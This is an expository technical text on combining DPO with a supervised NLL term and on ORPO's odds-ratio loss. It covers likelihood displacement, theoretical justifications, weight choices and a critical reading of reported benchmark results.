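Mixing DPO with a separate set of demonstrations protects what the model learned from those demonstrations. A simpler merger takes its imitation data from the preference pairs themselves. It keeps the DPO loss and adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(y_w),$$

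where $\alpha$ sets how much imitation counts. DPO already needs the probability of the chosen answer, so the extra term costs almost nothing to compute. In TRL, a software library for training language models, a user can switch it on by listing both losses and their weights, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows. The term's main purpose is to correct a weakness of DPO, which can lower the probability of the answers it is supposed to promote.

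### How the DPO loss can fall while good answers become less likely

Suppose a model and its reference both start with a log-probability of −50 for each of two 100-token answers, and $\beta = 0.1$. Training then lowers the chosen answer to −60 and the rejected one to −80. The implicit rewards are now −1 and −3, so the gap is 2 and the DPO loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.127, even though the chosen answer has become about 22,000 times less likely. The DPO loss would be the same if the log-probabilities had moved to −40 and −60.

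| | Start | Both answers fall | Chosen answer rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, chosen | −50 | −60 | −40 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −50 | −80 | −60 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| NLL of chosen, summed | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| NLL of chosen, per token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| DPO + per-token NLL, $\alpha = 1$ | 1.193 | 0.727 | 0.527 |
| DPO + summed NLL, $\alpha = 1$ | 50.693 | 60.127 | 40.127 |

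Adding the NLL term breaks the tie in favour of the last column. How strongly it favours that column depends on whether the loss sums the NLL over the answer's tokens or averages it. With the averaged version at $\alpha = 1$, the total loss still drops from 1.193 to 0.727 when both answers become less likely, so the term discourages that outcome but doesn't rule it out. The total would rise only if $\alpha$ were above 5.7. With the summed version, this threshold is 0.057 because the answer has 100 tokens. Weights from different papers therefore can't be compared without knowing which version each paper uses.

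The balance between the two terms also shifts during training. At the start, DPO pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up with a strength of $\beta/2 = 0.05$, and the per-token NLL term adds 0.01. By the time the reward gap reaches 2, DPO's push has shrunk to 0.012 while the NLL term's stays at 0.01, so the NLL term's share of the total upward push has grown from a sixth to nearly half.

The idea is about as old as DPO. SLiC-HF and RRHF, two methods from 2023, combined a ranking loss with a likelihood term. Contrastive preference optimisation, developed for machine translation in 2024, pairs a DPO-like loss with NLL on the chosen answer and drops the reference model. DPO-Positive, from the 2024 paper *Smaug*, penalises the model only when the chosen answer is less likely than it was under the reference model, whereas NLL keeps pushing that answer's probability up.

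### Where the lost probability goes

DPO can make the chosen answer less likely, even though its gradient pushes that answer up. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement and show that it can occur even with short answers and a small dataset. They used prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers.

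When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability, which reversed the meaning of the reply. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because variants with the same meaning, such as "yes", took its place. These figures are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs.

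This happens because a model scores each token by multiplying its internal state by that token's vector, and a DPO step moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose one coordinate of these vectors measures how affirmative a word is, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, and the vectors are otherwise the same. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +1, so the step moves the state towards the affirmative side. The score of "Never" falls fastest, as intended, but the score of "No" also falls and that of "Yes" rises.

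For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure from the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors it computes at each token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and the rejected answer, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

A higher score means that the two answers look more alike to the model. They tested the score by training on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each with a different score. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text itself, did not predict the effect.

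*DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on test data, so it extends beyond the pairs a model trains on. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that single updates also made answers similar in meaning to the chosen one more likely, and suggests this as a possible cause of displacement.

Razin and colleagues' most worrying result is that training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse fewer of them. They started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt, and a judge marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose which to prefer. DPO on the resulting pairs cut Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training against one refusal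 had also made other refusals less likely, so the models complied more often.

Adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. But keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores (adjusted for length), and training on them with plain DPO, raised refusals more. The log-probabilities make this result more interesting:

| Change in log-probability of chosen answers | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
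|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO + SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

The filtered runs produced more refusals than the runs with the SFT term, even though their chosen answers lost probability. A falling likelihood need not be harmful, because the probability can move to other good refusals. The SFT term keeps the chosen answer likely, which helps when the probability would otherwise move to compliant answers, but it does not make the pairs more informative. *AIPO* (2024) reports a similar pattern in repeated rounds of preference training, where performance improved while the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers declined. It still added a per-token NLL term to stabilise training, citing the report on Meta's Llama 3 models as one precedent.

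### The test on reasoning problems

The clearest evidence for the NLL term comes from tasks with a checkable answer. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) started from Llama-2-70B-chat and the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. The model generated 30 solutions to each problem. The researchers paired solutions that had the right final answer (chosen) with solutions that had a wrong one (rejected), making up to ten pairs per problem. They also added the dataset's own solution to the correct set, in case the model had found none. They trained the model on the 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, then used the new model to generate solutions for the next round.

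They used the per-token version of the loss, tried weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 in the first round and settled on 1. They also ran the method on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems). All figures are test accuracy in per cent:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-2-70B-chat) | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
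| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO + NLL, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO + NLL, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

The fourth and fifth rows are close to a direct test of merging. Both use the same pairs and the same two kinds of loss, but one applies the losses in sequence and the other applies them together. Training on the summed loss was better by 12.8 points on GSM8K and 7.2 on MATH, but by only 1.3 on ARC-Challenge. On GSM8K, running SFT on the chosen answers before DPO with NLL gave 73.1%, the same as DPO with NLL alone, so the extra SFT stage didn't help.

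Pang and colleagues looked at the log-probabilities of right and wrong solutions to find out why. On GSM8K, SFT alone raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as right ones, since the two share most of their wording. Plain DPO widened the gap between them but made right solutions less likely, especially after a first round of SFT. Training with both terms made right solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely.

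Displacement cannot fully explain the benefit of the NLL term, however. On ARC-Challenge and MATH, the chosen answers' log-probabilities rose slightly under plain DPO, and adding the NLL term still improved accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that DPO teaches a model to tell good reasoning from bad but not to produce it, partly because the chosen answer may be very unlike what the model would write. That reason fits poorly here, because the model itself wrote nearly all the chosen answers. A simpler interpretation is that the model learns more from a correct solution by imitating it directly, through the NLL term, than by comparing it with a rejected one.

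The gain may be specific to this setting. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the NLL term is necessary for off-policy data, or how their method would work on general instructions that have no single best answer. They also started from a chat model that had already been through SFT and RLHF.

### The adversarial-regulariser argument

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a theoretical reason for adding the imitation term. They address overoptimisation, in which a model drifts towards answers that a learned reward overrates because the comparison data does not cover them.

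Their smallest example has no prompt and three possible answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset consists of one pair, in which $a$ beats $b$. The DPO loss is then

$$\log\Big(1 + \big(\pi(b)/\pi(a)\big)^{\beta}\Big),$$

which reaches its minimum whenever $\pi(b) = 0$ and $\pi(a)$ is above zero. A model that gives half its probability to $a$ and half to $c$, the worst answer, is therefore a perfect solution. Adding $-\log \pi(a)$ to the loss removes this freedom, because the total is then lowest at $\pi(a) = 1$.

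The general argument starts from a cautious goal. Instead of trusting one estimated reward, it looks for the model that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y') - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $y$ is an answer from the model and $y'$ comes from a fixed baseline, such as the chosen answers in the dataset. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ measures how badly $r$ fits the recorded comparisons under Bradley-Terry, and $\eta$ sets the degree of caution. In the example, the data contain nothing about $c$, so the minimisation can assign it a very low reward without fitting the data any worse. A model that puts probability on $c$ therefore scores badly.

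This looks hard to compute, but it simplifies in three steps.

1. Under suitable conditions, the maximum and the minimum can change places, which leaves a search over reward functions with the best model for each one inside it.
2. For a fixed $r$, the best model $\pi_r$ has the same closed form as in the derivation of DPO, and its expected reward minus the KL penalty equals $\beta \log Z(x)$. The part multiplied by $\eta$ becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - r(x,y')$.
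3. Rewriting $r(x,y')$ in terms of $\pi_r$, as DPO does, cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves $-\beta \log \pi_r(y'\mid x)$ plus a constant.

The same substitution turns $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ into the DPO loss. The result is DPO plus $\eta\beta$ times the NLL of the baseline answers, so the SFT term serves the same purpose as the worst-case reward. In DPO's gradient for a pair, the chosen and rejected answers always receive equal and opposite weights, and $\beta$ changes only the size of the step. The SFT term changes the direction as well, because it adds weight to only one of the answers.

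Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that the gap between their model and any competitor shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of preference pairs. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward function is in the set being considered and takes values between 0 and $R$, and that the data cover the answers the competitor would give. Swapping the maximum and the minimum also requires the set of rewards to be compact and to have a convexity-like property. Linear reward models can meet this requirement, but the rewards that a neural language model can express are not guaranteed to. The result also applies to the exact optimum of the loss, which real training does not reach.

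Even where the assumptions hold, the bound can be too loose to be informative. It contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, which is about 22,000 for $R = 5$. With 60,000 pairs, roughly the size of UltraFeedback, the bound on the gap is at least 55, although no gap between two models can exceed 5. The theorem also sets $\eta$ and $\beta$ so that their product shrinks roughly as $1/N$, whereas Liu, Lu and colleagues chose $\eta$ by checking results on held-out data. Nor does the theory require imitating the chosen answers, since the initial model's own answers could serve as the baseline if the data covered them. The argument therefore supports adding some imitation term more strongly than it supports any particular version.

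Their experiments with 7-billion-parameter models show mostly small gains over DPO. With the Zephyr recipe for Mistral 7B, the SFT term raised the MT-Bench score from 7.28 to 7.38 and the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 21.15% to 23.28%. For a version of Google's Gemma, MT-Bench rose from 7.69 to 7.92 and AlpacaEval 2 from 15.36% to 15.51%. The Mistral model with the SFT term also won a direct comparison on 150 UltraFeedback prompts, judged by GPT-4, by 56% to 44%, but with a standard error of about 4 points. They list a single random seed. The larger gain was in arithmetic, as in the work of Pang and colleagues, with Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K rising from 45.3% to 49.9%.

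### How large the weight should be

Too small a weight on the imitation (NLL) term leaves DPO's weakness uncorrected, while a large one turns training into SFT on the chosen answers. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that no weight avoids both problems, because one high enough to correct DPO fully also lets the NLL gradient dominate and pull the model away from its reference, which DPO is partly meant to prevent.

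Experiments on chat have favoured very small weights. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and got the best AlpacaEval 2 result at 0.03. At 0.5, the SFT term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss always starts at 0.693, so the NLL must have been about 1.4, and a weight of 0.03 would have added only about 0.04 to the starting loss. An NLL of 1.4 is plausible as an average per token but far too low for the sum over a whole answer. If it was a per-token average, the best weight for chat was about one thirtieth of the weight that Pang and colleagues chose for reasoning.

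The difference probably comes from the chosen answers. In GSM8K, the chosen solutions reach the right result, and the model wrote most of them itself. In a chat dataset, the chosen answer is only the better of two, usually written by another model, and much of it may not be worth copying. Imitating the best UltraFeedback answers lowered Zephyr's MT-Bench score, and a heavy NLL term would push a merged run's score down too.

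A 2026 comparison shows how much can depend on the starting model. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports these AlpacaEval win rates, in per cent:

| Starting model | DPO | DPO + SFT term |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94.66 | 92.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 91.67 | 93.52 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 79.63 | 66.50 |

Adding the SFT term slightly raised one model's win rate, slightly lowered another's and lowered the third's by 13 points. These win rates come from the older AlpacaEval, which does not correct for length, so part of the difference may reflect shorter answers instead of worse ones. Still, a loss of that size makes it hard to consider the term a safe default.

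Instead of fixing the SFT weight, *Reg-DPO* (2025) set it equal to the coefficient in the DPO gradient when training a 14-billion-parameter video generator. The chosen sample therefore gets twice the weight of the rejected one throughout training. Training was more stable than with plain DPO, and in the tests with fixed weights, results kept improving as the weight grew. It is unclear whether larger weights would also help language models, since the chat results above point towards small ones.

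### The first stage usually remains

Nearly all of these runs merge the losses but keep the initial SFT stage. Pang and colleagues began with a chat model, Liu, Lu and colleagues with SFT models, and Razin and colleagues ran their refusal experiment on instruction-tuned models. The three starting models in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* had also been through SFT. The GSM8K ablation shows only that a further round of SFT on the chosen answers was unnecessary for a model that could already follow instructions.

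Starting from a raw pretrained model would be a harder test, because the NLL term would have to teach the model to answer at all. A weight of 0.03 would probably be far too low for that. Skipping SFT would not avoid displacement either, since Razin and colleagues saw similar falls in base models that had no SFT. ORPO addresses this harder case by making the SFT loss the main term and dropping the reference model.

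## ORPO: an odds-based penalty inside supervised fine-tuning

ORPO trains a raw pretrained model on preference pairs alone. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) developed it after looking at how SFT affects answers that are not in the training data.

### Imitation also raises rejected answers

"ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model" reports a pilot study that ran SFT on OPT-350M, a small open model, using only the chosen answers from HH-RLHF. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers rose together, and some rejected answers became more likely than the chosen ones.

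The two answers in a pair continue the same conversation in a similar style. Most of what the model learns from the chosen answer, such as the format and the topic's vocabulary, therefore makes the rejected answer more likely too. The pilot covers one small model and one dataset, but Pang and colleagues saw the same effect with Llama-2-70B-chat on GSM8K.

An older technique, unlikelihood training, penalises a list of unwanted tokens, such as words the model has just used. Hong and colleagues wanted a penalty that didn't need such a list, so they based it on the rejected answer.

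### The loss step by step

ORPO begins with the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. Its exponential is

$$P_\theta(y\mid x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The odds of the answer are

$$\text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

The penalty compares the odds of the two answers and passes the logarithm of their ratio through the same sigmoid that DPO uses:

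$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big).$$

The full loss adds this penalty, with weight $\lambda$, to the SFT loss on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}(y_w,y_l).$$

Take a pair whose answers have mean log-probabilities of −1.0 and −1.2:

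| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| $P$ | 0.368 | 0.301 |
| Odds | 0.582 | 0.431 |

The log odds ratio is 0.300, which gives a penalty of 0.554. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total loss is 1.0 + 0.055 = 1.055, and almost all of it comes from the imitation term.

Hong and colleagues interpret odds of $k$ as meaning that the model is $k$ times more likely to generate the answer than not. This isn't strictly true, because $P$ is an average over tokens. If the chosen answer has 100 tokens, the probability of generating exactly that text is $e^{-100}$, not 0.368. But the averaging is essential, because with the true probability of a long answer, $1-P$ would be almost exactly 1 and the odds would be almost equal to the probability.

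*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains why ORPO has no reference model by comparing the SFT term to a KL penalty, since both anchor the model to reasonable text. The comparison is loose because a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, whereas the SFT term moves it towards the chosen answers, including their weaker passages.

### What the gradient does

The penalty's gradient takes two steps to derive. Write $\text{OR}$ for the odds ratio, so that the penalty equals $\log(1 + 1/\text{OR})$. Its derivative with respect to $\log \text{OR}$ is $-1/(1+\text{OR})$. The log odds of an answer are $\log P - \log(1-P)$, and their derivative with respect to $\log P$ is

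$$1 + \frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{1}{1-P}.$$

Putting these together gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\frac{1}{1+\text{OR}}\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$

(The March 2024 preprint omits the minus sign.) Training moves against the gradient, so the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor in front is close to 1 when the model gives the rejected answer much higher odds than the chosen one, and it shrinks towards 0 as the chosen answer's relative odds rise.

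The preprint wrongly describes the factor $1/(1-P)$ as amplifying the gradient when the answer's likelihood is low. The factor grows with $P$, from 1.1 at $P = 0.1$ to 2 at $P = 0.5$ and 10 at $P = 0.9$. The preprint's next sentence, on the chosen answer, makes the opposite claim, that the model adapts faster "as the likelihood increases".

The mistake matters less for the chosen answer than it might seem, because as that answer becomes more likely, $1/(1-P)$ grows but $1/(1+\text{OR})$ shrinks. The table shows the net strength of the penalty's push before multiplying by $\lambda$, with the rejected answer fixed at $P = 0.301$ in the middle column and the chosen answer fixed at $P = 0.368$ in the last column.

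| $P$ of the answer being pushed | Upward push on the chosen answer | Downward push on the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 9.39 |

For the chosen answer, the push is strongest when the likelihood is low, as the preprint claims, although the factor it cites as the cause has the opposite effect. For the rejected answer, both factors increase with the likelihood and the push has no upper limit, whereas DPO's push on either answer never exceeds $\beta$. ORPO therefore pushes hardest against rejected answers that the model finds very predictable. A short label or stock phrase can easily have an average probability of 0.9 per token, which is rare for long chat answers.

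### How strong the penalty should be

In the worked pair, the SFT term pushes the chosen answer up with a strength of 1. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty adds 0.067 to that and pushes the rejected answer down by 0.061. Whether the rejected answer becomes less likely depends on how much training on the chosen one raises its probability.

Suppose the two answers' gradients are equally long and have a cosine similarity of $c$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the rejected answer's likelihood then falls in proportion to $0.061 - 1.067c$, so it rises whenever $c$ is above 0.06. That threshold is 0.23 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.36 at $\lambda = 1$. The gradients of two answers to the same prompt probably have a similarity above 0.06, so a weight of 0.1 should often fail to make the rejected answer less likely.

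Hong and colleagues observed much the same when they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of $\lambda$. At 0.1, the likelihood of the chosen answers rose, that of the rejected answers did not fall, and the two stayed close together. At 0.5, the likelihood of the chosen answers rose while that of the rejected answers fell. At 1.0, both fell and the gap between them widened, which is the likelihood displacement seen in DPO. An SFT term therefore does not always prevent displacement, even at full weight.

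The pilot study presents the rising probability of rejected answers as the problem to solve. To show that ORPO solves it, the paper reports another run of OPT-350M on HH-RLHF, with $\lambda = 1.0$, in which that probability fell while the probability of chosen answers rose about as much as under SFT. But the best-known ORPO models, based on Mistral, were trained with $\lambda = 0.1$, where the probability of rejected answers hardly falls. Those models may benefit from the small difference that the penalty makes between the two answers, or mostly from imitating good ones. A run with $\lambda = 0$ and otherwise identical settings would have shown which.

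The weight $\lambda$ also changes what the model is good at. Increasing it from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered Mistral's MT-Bench scores in extraction, maths and reasoning but raised them in STEM, humanities and roleplay. Hong and colleagues suggest that a wide margin makes the model adapt too closely to the chosen answers, which helps with open-ended prompts but hurts where there is one right answer. They add that a smaller $\lambda$ is not always better.

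### Odds or plain probabilities

Hong and colleagues argue that using the simpler ratio $P_w/P_l$ in the penalty would suppress the rejected answers too harshly while the model is still learning to answer. They drew 50,000 pairs of numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, treated each pair as the probabilities of two answers, and plotted the logarithms of both ratios. The log odds ratio had a much wider spread. A model trained on the probability ratio therefore has to push the two probabilities further apart to reach the same value inside the sigmoid, and so the same loss.

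The argument is right about the direction of the difference but overstates its size, because the probabilities of real answers are not uniformly distributed. Half of the uniform draws are above 0.5, where the two measures differ most. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the log probability ratio is 0.12 and the log odds ratio is 0.81. For the worked pair, with probabilities of 0.37 and 0.30, the log probability ratio is 0.20 and the log odds ratio is 0.30. For very unlikely answers, the two measures are nearly the same.

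Much of the difference is also due to scale. For uniform draws, the standard deviation is 2.57 for the log odds ratio and 1.41 for the log probability ratio, so multiplying the log probability ratio by 1.8 would give the two the same spread. The plot uses multipliers of 1.0 and 0.2. The lower value follows DPO-like methods, but DPO applies its $\beta$ to log-probabilities summed over the whole answer, so the same multiplier is a hundred times weaker when applied to an average over 100 tokens.

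They also trained one model with each ratio on UltraFeedback, using the same hyperparameters. With the probability ratio, the rejected answers' mean log-probability quickly fell below −4, an average probability of less than 2% per token. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit. The result supports their claim about suppression, but they did not tune the scale of the probability ratio or report how well either model answered prompts.

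Later evidence suggests that the choice matters little once the scale is tuned. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight preference losses and found no consistent advantage for odds over the ratio to a reference model. SimPO, which compares length-averaged log-probabilities without converting them to odds, did about as well as ORPO on chat. But every model in that comparison had been through SFT first, so the study does not test the case Hong and colleagues had in mind, in which the model learns to answer and learns preferences at the same time.

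### Results on small OPT models

The most controlled experiments in *ORPO* use OPT models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The SFT baseline trained on the chosen answers for one epoch, and the DPO and PPO baselines started from that SFT model. A reward model based on OPT-1.3B, trained on the same preference dataset, then picked the better of two models' answers to test prompts. The table gives ORPO's win rate in per cent, averaged over three rounds of sampling:

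| | HH-RLHF | | | UltraFeedback | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO against | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + PPO | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + PPO |
| OPT-125M | 84.0 | 41.7 | 66.1 | 73.2 | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| OPT-350M | 82.7 | 49.4 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 50.5 | 85.8 |
| OPT-1.3B | 78.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 | 69.4 | 57.8 | 65.7 |

ORPO loses to DPO on the smallest model and beats it on the largest, and Hong and colleagues present this as a trend that favours ORPO as models grow. But ORPO's win rate over plain SFT does not grow with model size, and on HH-RLHF it falls from 84.0% to 78.0%. If the win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model, the HH-RLHF results imply that DPO would beat SFT 88% of the time at 125 million parameters, 83% at 350 million and only 59% at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback, DPO's implied lead over SFT is also smallest at 1.3 billion. These DPO results are inferred from ORPO's win rates against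 SFT and DPO rather than measured, but they suggest that the trend is due more to DPO getting worse than to ORPO getting better.

The training settings make this plausible. All the DPO runs used $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate in the Zephyr recipe, and Hong and colleagues do not mention tuning either value for each model size. DPO's evaluation loss was usually rising by the third epoch, so they kept an earlier checkpoint. ORPO could train for up to ten epochs, and they again chose the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. PPO was also at a disadvantage because it trained against a 350-million-parameter reward model, while the larger reward model judged its answers.

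These numbers also depend on the reward model used as the judge. It was trained on HH-RLHF, so it measures how well an answer fits the preferences in that dataset, including any preference for length or tone. With only 1.3 billion parameters, it may measure even that unreliably.

### Results on Phi-2, Llama-2 and Mistral

For larger models, Hong and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone and used AlpacaEval, whose first version compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and whose second version compares them with GPT-4's. These are plain win rates in per cent, without the correction for length. The standard errors are between 1.0 and 1.8 points on the first version and at most 1 point on the second:

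| Model | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) + SFT | 48.37 | 0.11 |
| Phi-2 + SFT + DPO | 50.63 | 0.78 |
| Phi-2 + ORPO, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 71.80 | 6.35 |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | 71.34 | 4.96 |
| Llama-2 Chat 13B | 81.09 | 7.70 |
| Llama-2 7B + ORPO, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 81.26 | 9.44 |
| Zephyr-β (Mistral 7B) | 90.60 | 10.99 |
| Mistral-ORPO-α, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 87.92 | 11.33 |
| Mistral-ORPO-β, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 91.41 | 12.20 |

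Only the Phi-2 rows compare ORPO with a sequential pipeline that the same team ran. ORPO scored 21 points higher on AlpacaEval 1, far more than the sampling error. But DPO improved on SFT by only about 2 points, roughly the size of the error, and the SFT model almost never beat GPT-4. With so little gain from its second stage, the pipeline is a weak baseline, and ORPO's advantage may partly reflect longer training.

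Hong and colleagues report no such comparison for Llama-2. They trained SFT and SFT + DPO versions, with one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, but the outputs were too poor to evaluate. They take this as a sign that ORPO learns faster from limited data. A fault in the baseline is at least as likely, since one epoch of SFT on 60,000 good answers is normally enough to make a 7-billion-parameter model produce readable text. The rows for Llama-2 Chat can't replace the missing comparison, because Meta trained those models on its own data with RLHF, so they differ from the ORPO model in both data and method.

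The Mistral comparison has the same problem in a milder form. Zephyr-β was trained on about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues before UltraFeedback (the preprint gives 20,000), while Mistral-ORPO-α was trained for a single epoch on UltraFeedback. Mistral-ORPO-α scores 0.34 points higher than Zephyr-β on AlpacaEval 2, about a third of either model's standard error, and 2.7 points lower on AlpacaEval 1. Mistral-ORPO-β, the better of the two ORPO models, was trained with the same settings on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. The cleaning alone added 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 1 and 0.9 on AlpacaEval 2, and the second gain is larger than Mistral-ORPO-α's lead over Zephyr-β on that test.

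On MT-Bench, Mistral-ORPO-β scored 7.32 and Zephyr-β scored 7.34, even though the ORPO model was trained only on single-turn conversations. It was weak in coding and maths, which Hong and colleagues attribute to a lack of training data in those areas. On the most lenient version of IFEval, they report 66.19% for Mistral-ORPO-β and 61.63% for Mistral-ORPO-α, but no score for a model trained with another method.

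In the Mistral experiments, a raw model learned to answer instructions and reached about the level of a well-known DPO model from preference pairs alone, with no separate demonstrations and only one model in memory. These results do not show that the merged loss is better than running SFT and then DPO on the same pairs.

### Less varied answers to the same prompt

An imitation loss concentrates probability on the chosen answers, so the answers a model gives to one prompt may become more alike. To test this, Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 AlpacaEval prompts at a temperature of 1.0, turned them into vectors with Google's Gemini-Pro and measured their average cosine similarity, where a higher value means less variety.

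| Similarity between answers to | Phi-2, SFT then DPO | Phi-2, ORPO | Llama-2, SFT then DPO | Llama-2, ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same prompt | 0.801 | 0.891 | 0.889 | 0.901 |
| different prompts | 0.602 | 0.517 | 0.566 | 0.509 |

The ORPO models' answers varied less for the same prompt and more across different prompts. Hong and colleagues conclude that ORPO gives the desired tokens high probability and makes answers more specific to the instruction. Lower variety for one prompt is harmless if the answer is good, but it is a drawback for creative writing and for any later training that learns from differences between sampled answers.

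The Llama-2 figures are weak evidence, because they appear to involve the DPO model whose output was too poor to evaluate. Even for Phi-2, part of the difference in variety could come from rambling output by the DPO model.

### Variants of the loss

Gorbatovski and colleagues expand the ORPO penalty into three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log P_w - \log(1-P_l) + \log\big[P_w(1-P_l) + P_l(1-P_w)\big].$$

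In the worked pair these come to 1.000 + 0.358 − 0.804 = 0.554. The first term is the SFT loss, and the second is an unlikelihood penalty on the rejected answer. *ASFT* (2024) keeps only these two, so it scores each answer separately instead of comparing them. It argues that all losses based on the Bradley-Terry model, including DPO's, tend to lower the rejected answer faster than they raise the chosen one. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ASFT generally did worse than ORPO in their tests. They suggest that it keeps using the model's capacity on pairs that are already in the right order.

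Gorbatovski and colleagues consider the separate SFT term in ORPO potentially redundant because the penalty already contains the SFT loss. The third term of the expansion weakens that argument, because it can cancel the first. If the mean log-probability of the chosen answer drops from −1.0 to −3.0 and that of the rejected answer from −1.2 to −3.5, the penalty improves from 0.554 to 0.466 even though the chosen answer has become much less likely. So the penalty alone cannot teach a raw model to answer.

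Their variant avoids this difficulty by running SFT as a separate stage and then training on the penalty alone. It also multiplies the log odds ratio by a temperature $\beta$, which equals 1 in the original ORPO penalty. Tuning $\beta$ added 3.46 points to the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama 3.1 8B and 7.0 points to the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on summaries of Reddit posts. The best value was below 1 in all six combinations of model and task they tested, ranging from 0.7 for Mistral 7B down to 0.001 for a maths model. The wide spread that Hong and colleagues saw as the advantage of odds was therefore too wide in each case, at least for models that had already been through SFT. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two-stage version also beat the original ORPO, which merges SFT and preference optimisation into one stage.

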